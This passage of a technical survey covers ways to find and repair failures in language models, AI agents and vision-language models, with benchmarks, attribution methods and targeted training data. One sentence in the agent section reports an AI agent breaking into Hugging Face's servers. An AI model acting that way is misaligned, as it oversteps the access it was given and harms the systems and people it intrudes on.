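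With the facts supplied, seven of the eight models answered at least 83% of the simpler questions correctly. Accuracy on the harder questions ranged from 63% to 94%. Adding the extra statements raised it by another 3 to 15 points for every model, so some of the remaining errors came from missing information about how the facts fit together. This diagnosis matters less for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which answered 92% of the harder questions correctly without any help.

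Supplying a fact also tells the model which fact matters, so a model that had learned the fact but failed to recall it would improve too. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two asking for the band, each worded differently.

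Leading models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these and similar models had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend larger models or more training text for facts a model has not stored. For stored facts it cannot recall, they recommend giving it time to reason or changing the later stages of training.

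Their definitions make recall failures easier to find, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The lower recall of rare facts is harder to explain this way, because the same definitions apply to common facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from little-read pages, compared with 85% from popular ones.

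*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller hint, only the first token of the answer. As a control, it also tries equally plausible wrong first tokens. Other researchers train classifiers on a model's internal vectors to look for answers that the model doesn't output.

Failures with the same label can have different causes. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models could recognize the correct answer in 37.8% of the cases where they failed to recall it. Of the cases labeled as failures to apply knowledge, 29.1% involved related facts that the model could neither recall nor recognize, so practice at applying them would probably not have addressed the problem.

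A model can seem to have forgotten facts after fine-tuning when only the form of its answers has changed. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and got wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format for the automatic grader. Putting four example questions and answers in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers without retraining.

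## Finding and repairing the failing step in AI agents

Replacing one stage at a time works well for a system with two or three fixed stages. An agent may take fifty steps, and it chooses each one after seeing the result of the last, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step but shows no sign of trouble until it enters an infinite loop. An agent can also carry on after a mistake and deliver a wrong answer that looks normal, whereas a conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault.

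The records are also long. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files. Each pass through these records turned up evidence that earlier passes had missed, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Failures can also be hard to reproduce. A language model's output is partly random, so an agent may fail a task once and succeed on the next attempt. A developer may then not know whether a real defect, chance or a temporary fault in a tool caused the failure.

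### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the failing step by an imagined correction. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow from the change. If the run would now succeed, step t is a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the decisive step is the earliest:

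t* = min { t : the recorded run fails, but succeeds once step t is corrected }

Suppose a manager asks an agent whether the company overspent its travel budget of €20,000 for March 2026. The correct answer is no, but the agent answers yes:

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | Two files, travel_2025 and travel_2026 |
| 2 | Opens travel_2025 | The file loads normally |
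| 3 | Asks for the column "Amuont" | An error message |
| 4 | Asks for the column "Amount" | The figures for March |
| 5 | Adds them up | €46,000 |
| 6 | Compares the total with the budget, without checking the year | An apparent overspend |
| 7 | Answers the manager | "Yes, by €26,000" |

Step 3 produced the only error message, but correcting it would not fix the answer, because the agent had already opened the wrong file. Correcting either step 2 or step 6 would fix it. At step 6, checking the dates would have sent the agent back to the right file. Step 2 is the decisive step because it is the earlier of the two, but step 6 may be a better place for a repair, because a date check there would also catch wrong files that the agent opened for other reasons.

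### The first measurements

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were realistic questions that required searching the web or reading files, many from the GAIA benchmark. Three experts labeled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

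The resulting dataset, Who&When, tests whether a language model can find the same agent and step. The researchers tried showing the model the whole trace at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. When other researchers later picked steps at random from the same 184 traces, they were right 13.7% of the time.

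In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set the broader task of finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, nearly six per trace. Their taxonomy covers reasoning errors (such as inventing a tool's output), planning errors (such as repeating the same call) and execution errors (such as a missing access key). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 11% on joint accuracy, which requires getting both the location and the type right. For the programming traces, the researchers provoked errors by adding constraints such as limits on output length, so the counts don't show how common each type is in ordinary use.

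The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, classifies failures without locating them. They drew up its 14 failure modes from 150 traces, with experts whose labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88), according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarizes the three groups into which the modes fall:

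- **System design:** an agent violates its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent ignores what another one tells it, restarts the conversation or drifts off the task.
- **Verification:** the agents check the result badly or not at all.

A language model then applied the taxonomy to more traces, bringing the total to 1,642, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that this model agreed with experts 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that about 74% agreement would arise by chance, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces.

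MAST came from studying agents that share a workspace, so it fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that belong to different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's 14 failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, had no counterpart in these systems, and new modes appeared, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

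### Asking a model to read the trace

Newer models are only slightly better on TRAIL. When Raj and colleagues let GPT-5.5 search each trace with tools, its first attempt reached a joint accuracy of 14.3%. They suspected that judge models settle on a plausible diagnosis too early, so they gave the model three more turns, each time asking it to challenge its answer and look at evidence it had not yet read. This raised joint accuracy to 20.7%, compared with 17.0% when they only asked it to reconsider. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 13.3% to 15.2%.

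The method helped more on 50 much longer traces, half of which exceeded 286,000 tokens. On these, it raised Opus 4.8's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.47 to 0.61, while just asking the model to reconsider had almost no effect. For GPT-5.5, however, the method and the request to reconsider both raised the score from 0.36 to 0.57. On the short traces of Who&When, the model had already seen most of the evidence, and further turns often led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

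A stronger model is not always better at finding the failing step. In *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model traces how an error spread, proposes repairs and estimates whether each would have worked, without running any of them. The paper tested five models on all of Who&When. On the shorter traces, accuracy at naming the failing step ranged from 40% with Kimi K3 to 52% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On the longer traces, Kimi K3 was the most accurate at 31%, and Gemini reached 26%.

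Some of the apparent mistakes come from the labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed the 29 hand-built GAIA cases in Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. The instructions also affected accuracy. Numbering the steps and including the annotators' guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the longer traces from 6% to 24%.

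### Learning what a successful run looks like

Another approach needs no judge at all. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small network called OAT on about 100 successful runs. A language model first turns each step into a vector. OAT learns how these vectors normally change over a run, then flags the steps of a failed run whose vectors lie far from its prediction:

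score of step t = ‖actual vector − predicted vector‖²

OAT had an F1 score of 0.44 on 88 failed runs of the kind it had trained on, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.18 for GPT-5. A standard outlier detector that scored each step separately reached 0.41, so learning the order of steps added little. OAT's main advantage is speed. It took about a second per run, including computing the vectors, while GPT-5 took nearly 40.

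OAT did less well on Who&When, whose traces look different from its training runs. Its three guesses per trace included the labeled step 45% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5, which could also name several steps. But most of these traces have ten steps or fewer, and three random guesses on a ten-step trace would include the labeled step 30% of the time.

Unusual steps are often the consequences of a mistake. In one Who&When trace, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover, and these failed attempts look stranger than the click itself. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, designed a method called SOAP that passes suspicion back to earlier steps. It learns from failed runs and first scores each step by how far its vector departs from common patterns. It then uses attention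 weights, which set how much a language model draws on each earlier token, to estimate how strongly each later step depends on an earlier one:

new score = own score + γ × weighted average of the later steps' scores

Later steps get more weight the more they depend on the step in question, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion passes back to it from later steps. This correction raised accuracy on the shorter traces from 39% to 48%, but on the longer ones only from 33% to 34%.

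Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues also ran the earlier methods on the same half of Who&When. All the methods in this table used the same small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to name a single step, and did not see the correct answer to the task:

| Method | 63 shorter traces | 29 longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that reads the whole trace once | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| ErrorProbe, in which a second model checks the judge's diagnosis | 39.7% | 21.8% |
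| OAT | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP leads ErrorProbe by five traces among the shorter ones and about four among the longer ones. It also needs some labels, because the researchers chose its settings using a fifth of the traces, for which they knew the decisive step. Still, the best methods now find the exact step far more often than a single reading of the trace does, even with a small model.

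### Editing the step and rerunning the agent

All of these methods are scored against human labels, which are themselves predictions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. DoVer makes the change and observes the result. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into attempts, each starting with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
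3. It writes an edit, which changes either the plan or an instruction from the coordinating agent to another agent.
4. The software restores the saved state just before that step, inserts the edit and runs the agents from there, three times per edit.

Ma and colleagues tested DoVer on failures from three sets of web tasks and one set of math problems:

| Tasks | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded |
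|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% |
| Other GAIA tasks, all from the easiest level | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus math problems | 198 | 49.0% |

DoVer counts a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. On the web tasks, this happened for 49 of the 234 edits. Another 16 brought the agents measurably closer to the answer. A further 46 were refuted, meaning that the agents carried out the edit but made no real progress. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help.

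The remaining 123 edits were inconclusive, often because the agents could not follow the new instruction. In one edit, the browsing agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. The researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. Even when the suspected step is the right one, a rerun can fail because the agent lacks a necessary ability or makes a second, unrelated mistake later.

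### What chance does to a rerun

A successful rerun does not prove the diagnosis either, since the agents might have succeeded on a second try without any edit. Suppose they would do so 20% of the time. A useless edit would then succeed in at least two of three reruns with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

DoVer tests about three edits per failed web task. If all three were useless and each independently had a 10% chance of looking validated, the chance that at least one would look validated is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

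The remedy is to rerun the agents from the same point without the edit, equally often, and compare success rates. Ma and colleagues' main results do not include this control. They tried two ways of prompting for a better answer after the run had ended, and neither rescued any of 26 failed GAIA tasks. But these methods don't restart the agents from the middle of the run. The control matters most for the math problems, where the agents originally failed only 214 of 2,400. Some of those failures may have been bad luck, which a plain rerun would also have fixed.

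### Repairing a workflow

Many companies build agents as workflows, which are chains of nodes that each do one job, such as calling a language model, searching documents or running code. A fault may lie in a node's instructions or in the connections between nodes, and developers can fix either without retraining a model. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowFixer, a program that automates these repairs.

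FlowFixer has a language model write checks for each node in a workflow, for example that a travel plan must stay within the budget. It runs the checks on the recorded outputs and treats nodes that fail many of them as likely sources of the failure, giving extra weight to early nodes because their mistakes spread. It then picks a cause from a list of 16 and proposes an edit, such as rewriting a prompt or inserting a node. A screening stage rejects edits that would break the workflow, and FlowFixer tests the rest by running the edited workflow on the original input.

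In one example, a workflow planned a summer trip to Iceland but left out hotels and included activities unsuitable for summer. FlowFixer traced both faults to an early node that splits the request into smaller tasks. The node's prompt lacked an instruction to keep the traveler's constraints, so the repair was to rewrite the prompt.

FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 failures from three commercial platforms. GEPA, which improves prompts by having a language model read traces, repaired 58.8%, and SWE-agent, which was built for ordinary software, repaired 43.7%. FlowFixer used about 17,000 tokens per repair, while the other methods used between 14,000 and 38,000. Without its memory of earlier repairs and failed attempts, FlowFixer repaired only 41.7% of failures, fewer than either GEPA or SWE-agent.

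These rates probably overstate how many workflows would keep working after the repair. FlowFixer counts a repair as successful if the workflow passes on the input that originally failed, and it can retry until its budget runs out. A repair might therefore pass once by chance, or work for the trip to Iceland but fail on the next customer's request.

### Writing a prompt from an error taxonomy

Prompt optimizers search for instructions that work across many inputs. In GEPA, a language model reads the traces from each prompt to find what went wrong, then rewrites or combines prompts. GEPA maintains a varied pool by keeping the prompts that do best on different subsets of the examples. Testing so many candidates takes a lot of compute.

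*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) replaces most of this search with error analysis. Its method, ETGPO, runs the model five times on a set of questions and collects the wrong answers. Like ErrorMap, it has a language model find the first error in each answer and group similar errors. It drops categories that occur in only one question and keeps the ten most common of the rest. For each category, the language model writes a description, advice, and an example of the wrong and the right approach. ETGPO adds all of this to the original prompt.

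Singh and colleagues compared it with GEPA and with MIPROv2, which searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. They used six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general questions:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: average accuracy | Tokens used to find the prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1: average accuracy | Tokens used to find the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 66.1% | | 74.2% | |
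| MIPROv2 | 67.2% | 10.5 million | 77.2% | 13.2 million |
| GEPA | 67.7% | 6.5 million | 75.9% | 6.3 million |
| ETGPO | 69.1% | 2.3 million | 77.5% | 2.0 million |

ETGPO's reduction in token use is clearer than its gain in accuracy. It used about a third as many tokens as GEPA with both models, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than the next-best optimizer's with one model and 0.3 points higher with the other. The researchers ran each optimizer once per benchmark, so a second run might reverse the smaller difference. The token counts also exclude later use of the finished prompt, which is much longer than the original and which the model has to process with every question.

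Accuracy rose by six to seven points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, but by less than one point on MMLU-Pro, where many questions need specific knowledge that general advice cannot supply.

Singh and colleagues tested how much the taxonomy contributed by writing the advice directly from ten raw failures instead. On FOLIO and a set of competition mathematics problems, average accuracy was 62.4% with the original prompt, 65.3% with advice from the raw failures and 66.6% with the full method. About two thirds of the gain came from showing the optimizer unsorted mistakes. These figures come from the same questions that supplied the mistakes, so accuracy may be lower on new ones. Shortening the advice to a sentence or two per category lowered the average to 64.4%, which was worse than skipping the taxonomy.

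## Collecting and generating data for known weaknesses

If a model fails on night photos because its training set had too few of them, the team can fix this by adding more, but not by changing the prompt. They can search existing collections for real night photos, pay people to take and label new ones, or generate them. Real examples are the most similar to what the model will see in use, but may be scarce if the failure is rare. People can produce examples of almost any weakness, but slowly. Generated examples are cheap to produce, but their labels may be wrong, or they may lack the features that make real examples hard.

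The team also has to decide how many examples to add and what to mix them with. Inoculation by fine-tuning sometimes needed only 100 examples, but projects that try to repair many weaknesses at once have used from a thousand to more than a million. Training on the new examples alone can damage the model's other abilities, so most teams mix in earlier or general training examples, which is called replay.

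### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write questions while a model answers them live, trying to find ones it gets wrong. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model answering. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than those trained on the other questions on other adversarial test sets, but worse on varied tests from other sources, possibly because questions that fool one model don't resemble the ones people normally ask.

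In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced the workers with a language model trained to write questions that a target model fails. They trained the target model on these questions and, for comparison, on an equal number that the same language model had written before that training. On a set of school mathematics problems, the target model scored 80.9% with the first set of questions and 81.4% with the second. On a harder version of the problems, it scored 59.3% and 59.0%, respectively.

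The failure-seeking questions were more useful for teaching a model to be less confident when it is wrong. With 2,448 questions, they raised the score for this from 0.685 to 0.703. Using 10,000 ordinary questions instead of 2,448 raised it further, to 0.729, so when questions are easy to produce, writing more of them may be better than targeting the model's failures. With 10,000 failure-seeking questions, the score was 0.763.

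### Testing whether more data would help

He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, proposed a test to run before paying for new data. It clusters the development examples and picks the clusters with the most errors. For each one, it trains a new copy of the model on the original training data plus part of the cluster, then measures two changes:

generalization = new accuracy − old accuracy, on the rest of the cluster

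interference = old accuracy − new accuracy, on the whole development set

A cluster is worth expanding only if generalization is high and interference is near zero. When the researchers clustered movie reviews so that every cluster had a single label, generalization averaged 13 points but interference averaged 19, probably because the model only learned to give that label more often. Clusters with mixed labels gave 1.1 points of generalization and almost no interference.

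On a third task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, every way of clustering caused high interference. The labels were inconsistent. Annotators had marked "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" as duplicates, but not "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?". The remedy was to clean the labels, and a trial of adding data brought no clear benefit.

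GPT-3 wrote examples similar to those in 12 clusters of movie reviews and sentence pairs where a model was weak. A person then spent up to 90 minutes per cluster labeling the new examples and keeping those the model got wrong. Fine-tuning the model on these and a sample of the original data raised its accuracy on the weak clusters from 81.5% to 83.0% for the reviews and from 60.6% to 64.9% for the sentence pairs. Overall accuracy rose by 0.55 points for the reviews, or about two of the 436 test sentences, and by 0.16 points for the sentence pairs.

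He and colleagues also had GPT-3 generate the same number of new examples from randomly chosen reviews. This untargeted data lowered accuracy on the weak clusters to 78.9% and overall accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%.

### SwS: new problems from old failures

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to learn directly from failures. For mathematics, the model typically writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

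advantage = (r − average r for the problem) / standard deviation of r

If every answer is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are set to zero and the model learns nothing. The problems a model always fails therefore reveal a weakness but cannot repair it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, used them to generate related problems that the model can sometimes solve:

1. **Record failures.** During a first round of training, SwS tracks the model's accuracy on each problem. A problem counts as a failure if accuracy never reaches 50% and tends to fall over time.
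2. **Extract concepts.** A language model lists the concepts behind each failure, such as "properties of equilateral triangles". SwS recombines concepts from the same branch of mathematics, favoring ones that fit together.
3. **Divide the budget.** Each branch gets new problems in proportion to its failure rate. If the model fails 30% of geometry problems and 10% of algebra problems, geometry gets three times as many.
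4. **Write and check problems.** A language model writes the problems, and others rate them. SwS drops any with a "bad" rating or too few "perfect" ones.
5. **Find the answers.** A reasoning model solves each problem several times. SwS keeps the problem only if at least half of the answers agree.
6. **Filter by difficulty.** SwS keeps problems that the model under training solves in, for example, 25% to 75% of attempts.
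7. **Train again.** The model continues training on the original problems and 40,000 new ones.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other copies on the original problems for the same number of steps. These are the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Starting model | Original problems only | SwS | Gain in points | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
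| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% | 58.3% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |

Two of the eight benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a contest with only 30 problems a year, and the main results count a single attempt at each problem. On the 2025 contest, SwS raised the largest model's score from 2 problems to 12, a gain of 33 percentage points. Averaged over 32 attempts, the gain was 7 points. The last column uses these averages, which are steadier.

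Because the number of training steps was equal, longer training cannot explain the result, but the 40,000 new problems could. To test the effect of targeting, the researchers took 40,000 problems from an existing collection, choosing either those most similar to the model's failures or random ones. The similar problems led to higher accuracy. The model soon solved many of the random problems on every attempt, after which it could learn nothing more from them. The advantage may therefore come from difficulty as much as from topic, and random problems of matched difficulty would be a better comparison.

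With SwS, the 7B model also solved more of the problems it had consistently failed, including 20% more in intermediate algebra and 5% more in geometry. But those problems were still in its training data, so the gains do not show how it would do on held-out failures. The method also depends on help from other models. When a 14B model wrote, checked and answered its own problems, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and its 32-attempt AIME scores fell.

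### VisionPsy-Nano: a teacher that looks for weaknesses

In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) built a vision-language model small enough to run on a phone. They started from nanoVLM, which has 460 million weights and averaged 54.9 out of 100 on 17 benchmarks.

They gave it two rounds of ordinary training before looking for failures, so that the search would find only failures that such training doesn't fix. The first round used about 6 million general examples. The second used a mix of 7.5 million, which included the general data as replay and added more documents, charts, spatial questions and instructions. When the researchers trained on the added data alone, without replay or the usual separate learning rates for the model's parts, the score on documents fell from 71.3 to 61.8. With both safeguards, it was 70.9. The safeguards also improved the score on following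 instructions, the main target of the new data, from 58.8 to 65.3.

The researchers then looked for failures in two ways. They ran the model on every item in its training pool and kept those that it got wrong and whose stored answers were reliable. They also had a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, act as a teacher that questions the smaller one. The teacher worked with images from 52 sources and drew more of them from sources where the model was failing:

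chance of drawing from source s ∝ 0.35 / number of sources + 0.65 × failure rate on s

The constant term keeps every source in play. If the failure rates are scaled to add up to 1, a source on which the model never fails still supplies 0.35/52, or about 0.7%, of the images. Each round had four steps:

1. **Plan.** For each of 21 images, the teacher writes up to four questions aimed at weaknesses in a catalogue.
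2. **Answer.** The small model answers them as it would in normal use.
3. **Judge.** The teacher grades the answers with the image in view.
4. **Reflect.** The teacher reads the 40 most recent failures and rewrites the catalogue, merging, revising or adding entries.

The catalogue began with 13 weaknesses that the researchers suspected, such as misreading prices and codes. The teacher made the entry on prices and codes more specific, noting for example that the model read "35%" as "39". It also added 24 entries, including misinterpreting stem-and-leaf plots and answering simple arithmetic with gibberish. The model failed or partly failed 78% of the graded questions, but this rate reflects how the teacher chose them and does not predict how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

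All 24 new entries appeared in the first 51 of 300 rounds, but the catalogue may still have been incomplete. The teacher never generated a question to test one of the originally suspected weaknesses, geometry and multi-step mathematics, and the paper's examples show the finished model failing at geometry. The loop also cannot record a failure that the teacher doesn't detect.

### From a catalogue to six specialists

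The researchers used the failed items from the training pool to decide what to repair, and the catalogue to decide what kind of data to make. For each item, the teacher kept the trusted answer fixed and wrote an explanation leading to it, a rewording of the question, or a harder question answerable from the image alone. It then answered again from the image without seeing the stored answer. The researchers kept the item only if the teacher's repeated answers agreed. This check removes the teacher's occasional mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

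At least 62% of the 1.73 million new targeted examples came from public data on charts, documents and mathematics. The rest came from a set that included generated examples. The researchers also added 2 million earlier examples as replay.

They grouped the weaknesses into six areas and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each. To combine these specialists into one model, they used an existing method called TIES:

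1. Subtract the shared starting weights from each specialist's weights, which leaves the changes made by its training.
2. Keep the largest 20% of each specialist's changes and set the others to zero.
3. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the sum is positive or negative.
4. Average only the changes with that sign, scale the result, and add it to the starting weight.

Suppose three specialists changed a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The sum is positive, so TIES averages only the two positive changes and gets +0.3. A plain average would be +0.1 because it includes the negative change. The merged model is the same size as each specialist and runs just as fast.

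### How much the targeting added

The finished model averaged 62.3 on the 17 benchmarks, 7.4 points above nanoVLM. The general training contributed 5.1 points, the second round 1.3, and the specialists and their merging 1.0. Hashmi and colleagues also trained specialists on random data, in the same amount as the targeted data:

| Model | Documents | Perception | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
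| Before the repair | 70.9 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 65.3 |
| Best specialist, random data | 70.3 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 64.5 |
| Best specialist, targeted data | 72.5 | 61.9 | 51.9 | 65.2 |
| Plain average of specialists | 72.1 | 61.8 | 52.2 | 65.1 |
| TIES merge | 73.4 | 61.5 | 52.5 | 65.4 |

Targeted data beat random data in all four areas, which the paper emphasizes, but only the document score rose clearly above its starting point, by 1.6 points. In the other three areas, targeted training changed the score by at most 0.2 points, and it beat random data mostly because the random data made the model slightly worse. The targeted mixtures also included new sources, while the random data may have resembled what the model had already seen. Some of the gain on documents could therefore have come from new material rather than from the diagnosis.

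The diagnosis was more clearly useful for a failure that the benchmarks missed. Small models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the output limit. On 395 prompts that call for long answers, nanoVLM did this 4 times and the merged model 17 times, even though the merged model's benchmark average had risen. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that ended properly and one that got stuck, and trained the model to prefer the first. Afterwards it got stuck once. The benchmark average didn't change, because most of the benchmarks use answers too short to reveal the problem.

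### Splitting by document before reading the errors

A fix can look better than it is if the examples used to test it resemble the ones used to design it. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the SeerRay Team guarded against this while building a model that reads documents. To find hard cases, the team searched for regions of a page, such as tables and formulas, where several other models agreed on the text but its own model gave different readings on repeated attempts. This method misses errors that the model makes the same way every time.

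Before anyone analyzed these cases, the team split them at random by source document into a training part and a validation part. All regions from one document went to the same part, along with near-duplicates and any synthetic examples derived from them. An AI agent then studied only the training part, diagnosed the errors, and generated variants that kept the difficulty, such as merged table cells, but changed the content and appearance. In every round, the team also kept the validation documents out of the general training data.

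The rule matters because two tables from one report often share a font, a layout and even some numbers. If one is in the training data, the model may read the other correctly without having learned to read such tables in general. Splitting by individual example rarely prevents this. Hashmi and colleagues removed training images that also appeared in their benchmarks, and those 5,741 images accounted for 35,649 training examples, or about six per image. If a team held out a random fifth of such examples, a held-out example whose image appears in five others would have a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of sharing that image with the training data.

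Splitting before the analysis also stops the analyst from designing a repair around the validation cases, much as Ng's Blackbox set does. The SeerRay Team still used its validation part to choose among recipes and decide when to stop, so the team says this part is not a final test. The team also did not report how much the failure-driven data improved the model.

Duplicates can be hard to spot. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, found that 50 of the 76 images in CHAMELEON, a popular test set of camouflaged animals, were copies of common training images. The usual check, which compares files byte by byte, missed the copies because they were in a different format.

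### When targeted data beats generic data

Dobhal and Singh also carefully tested targeting and found no benefit. Their models outline camouflaged animals, and a generator makes new training images by painting new backgrounds around real animals. They chose 1,000 images either at random or by favoring the kinds of photo on which the model was least certain. Over eight training runs with each method, targeting raised the score by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1, well below the 0.0069 they required to rule out chance. In a smaller experiment, they chose images using the model's true error on the test set, which would be unknown in a real project, and this did no better.

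They also showed that random data can be a misleading comparison, because targeted data differ from random data both in which examples they favor and in how heavily they concentrate on a few kinds. The researchers therefore tried an equally concentrated set aimed at the photos the model was most certain about, and it scored no worse than the targeted set. The results don't rule out a small benefit from targeting, of up to about 0.007.

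One possible reason is that a generator may not reproduce what makes the real cases hard. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) studied images of injuries and welds. Classifiers trained on real injury images recognized hand-picked generated images more reliably than matching real ones, so the generated images gave the classifiers little new to learn. Adding more generated images did not reliably help.

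Results for language models are more favorable. CRAFT, the method based on grading criteria, consistently beat random data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports an average of 45.2% on four benchmarks with a step that profiles the model's weaknesses and 43.2% without it, though more than half of the difference came from one benchmark. *S³-R1* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, found that new questions based on hard examples worked better than ones based on random examples. But the model learned nothing from the new questions unless they were mixed with the original ones.

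Targeted data seems to help most once generic training no longer improves the model. In VisionPsy-Nano, general data produced most of the improvement, but once the model had absorbed that data, adding more random data produced none. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) likewise reports that practice on missing skills improved models that benefited little from ordinary retraining. Because a model with many weak groups probably needs better data or more training overall, He and colleagues advise using their method last.

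The measured benefit also depends on which examples a team tests. A large gain on a small group, such as the night photos, barely changes the overall score, which is more useful for checking whether the new data made the model worse elsewhere.

Many published comparisons of targeted data with other data change more than the targeting. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) found that training small models on generated questions and answers worked much better than training them on the same number of original examples. If targeted generated data works better than original data, the benefit may therefore come from the model that wrote the answers rather than from the targeting. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in the CRAFT experiments by using the same generator, the same teacher for the answers and the same number of examples for targeted and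 random data.

The amount of training also needs to match, since adding examples usually means more weight updates. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) trained models to find names and other identifying details in animals' medical records. When each model made the same number of passes through its data, accuracy kept rising as the share of generated records grew to 90%. When the researchers fixed the number of weight updates instead, accuracy peaked at a 50% share.

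## Changing the architecture: weak vision in vision-language models

New training data cannot fix every weakness. If a vision encoder turns a dog facing left and a dog facing right into nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information for telling them apart, and the obvious fix is a different encoder. In early 2024, researchers attributed failures in vision-language models to this kind of encoder weakness. Later tests found much of the supposedly missing detail in the encoder's output and identified the language model as the main cause.

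### Image pairs that look alike to CLIP

Most open vision-language models of 2023 used CLIP as their encoder. Its training on captions may lead it to neglect details that they rarely mention. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for such details by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They measured how alike two images are to an encoder by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

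similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

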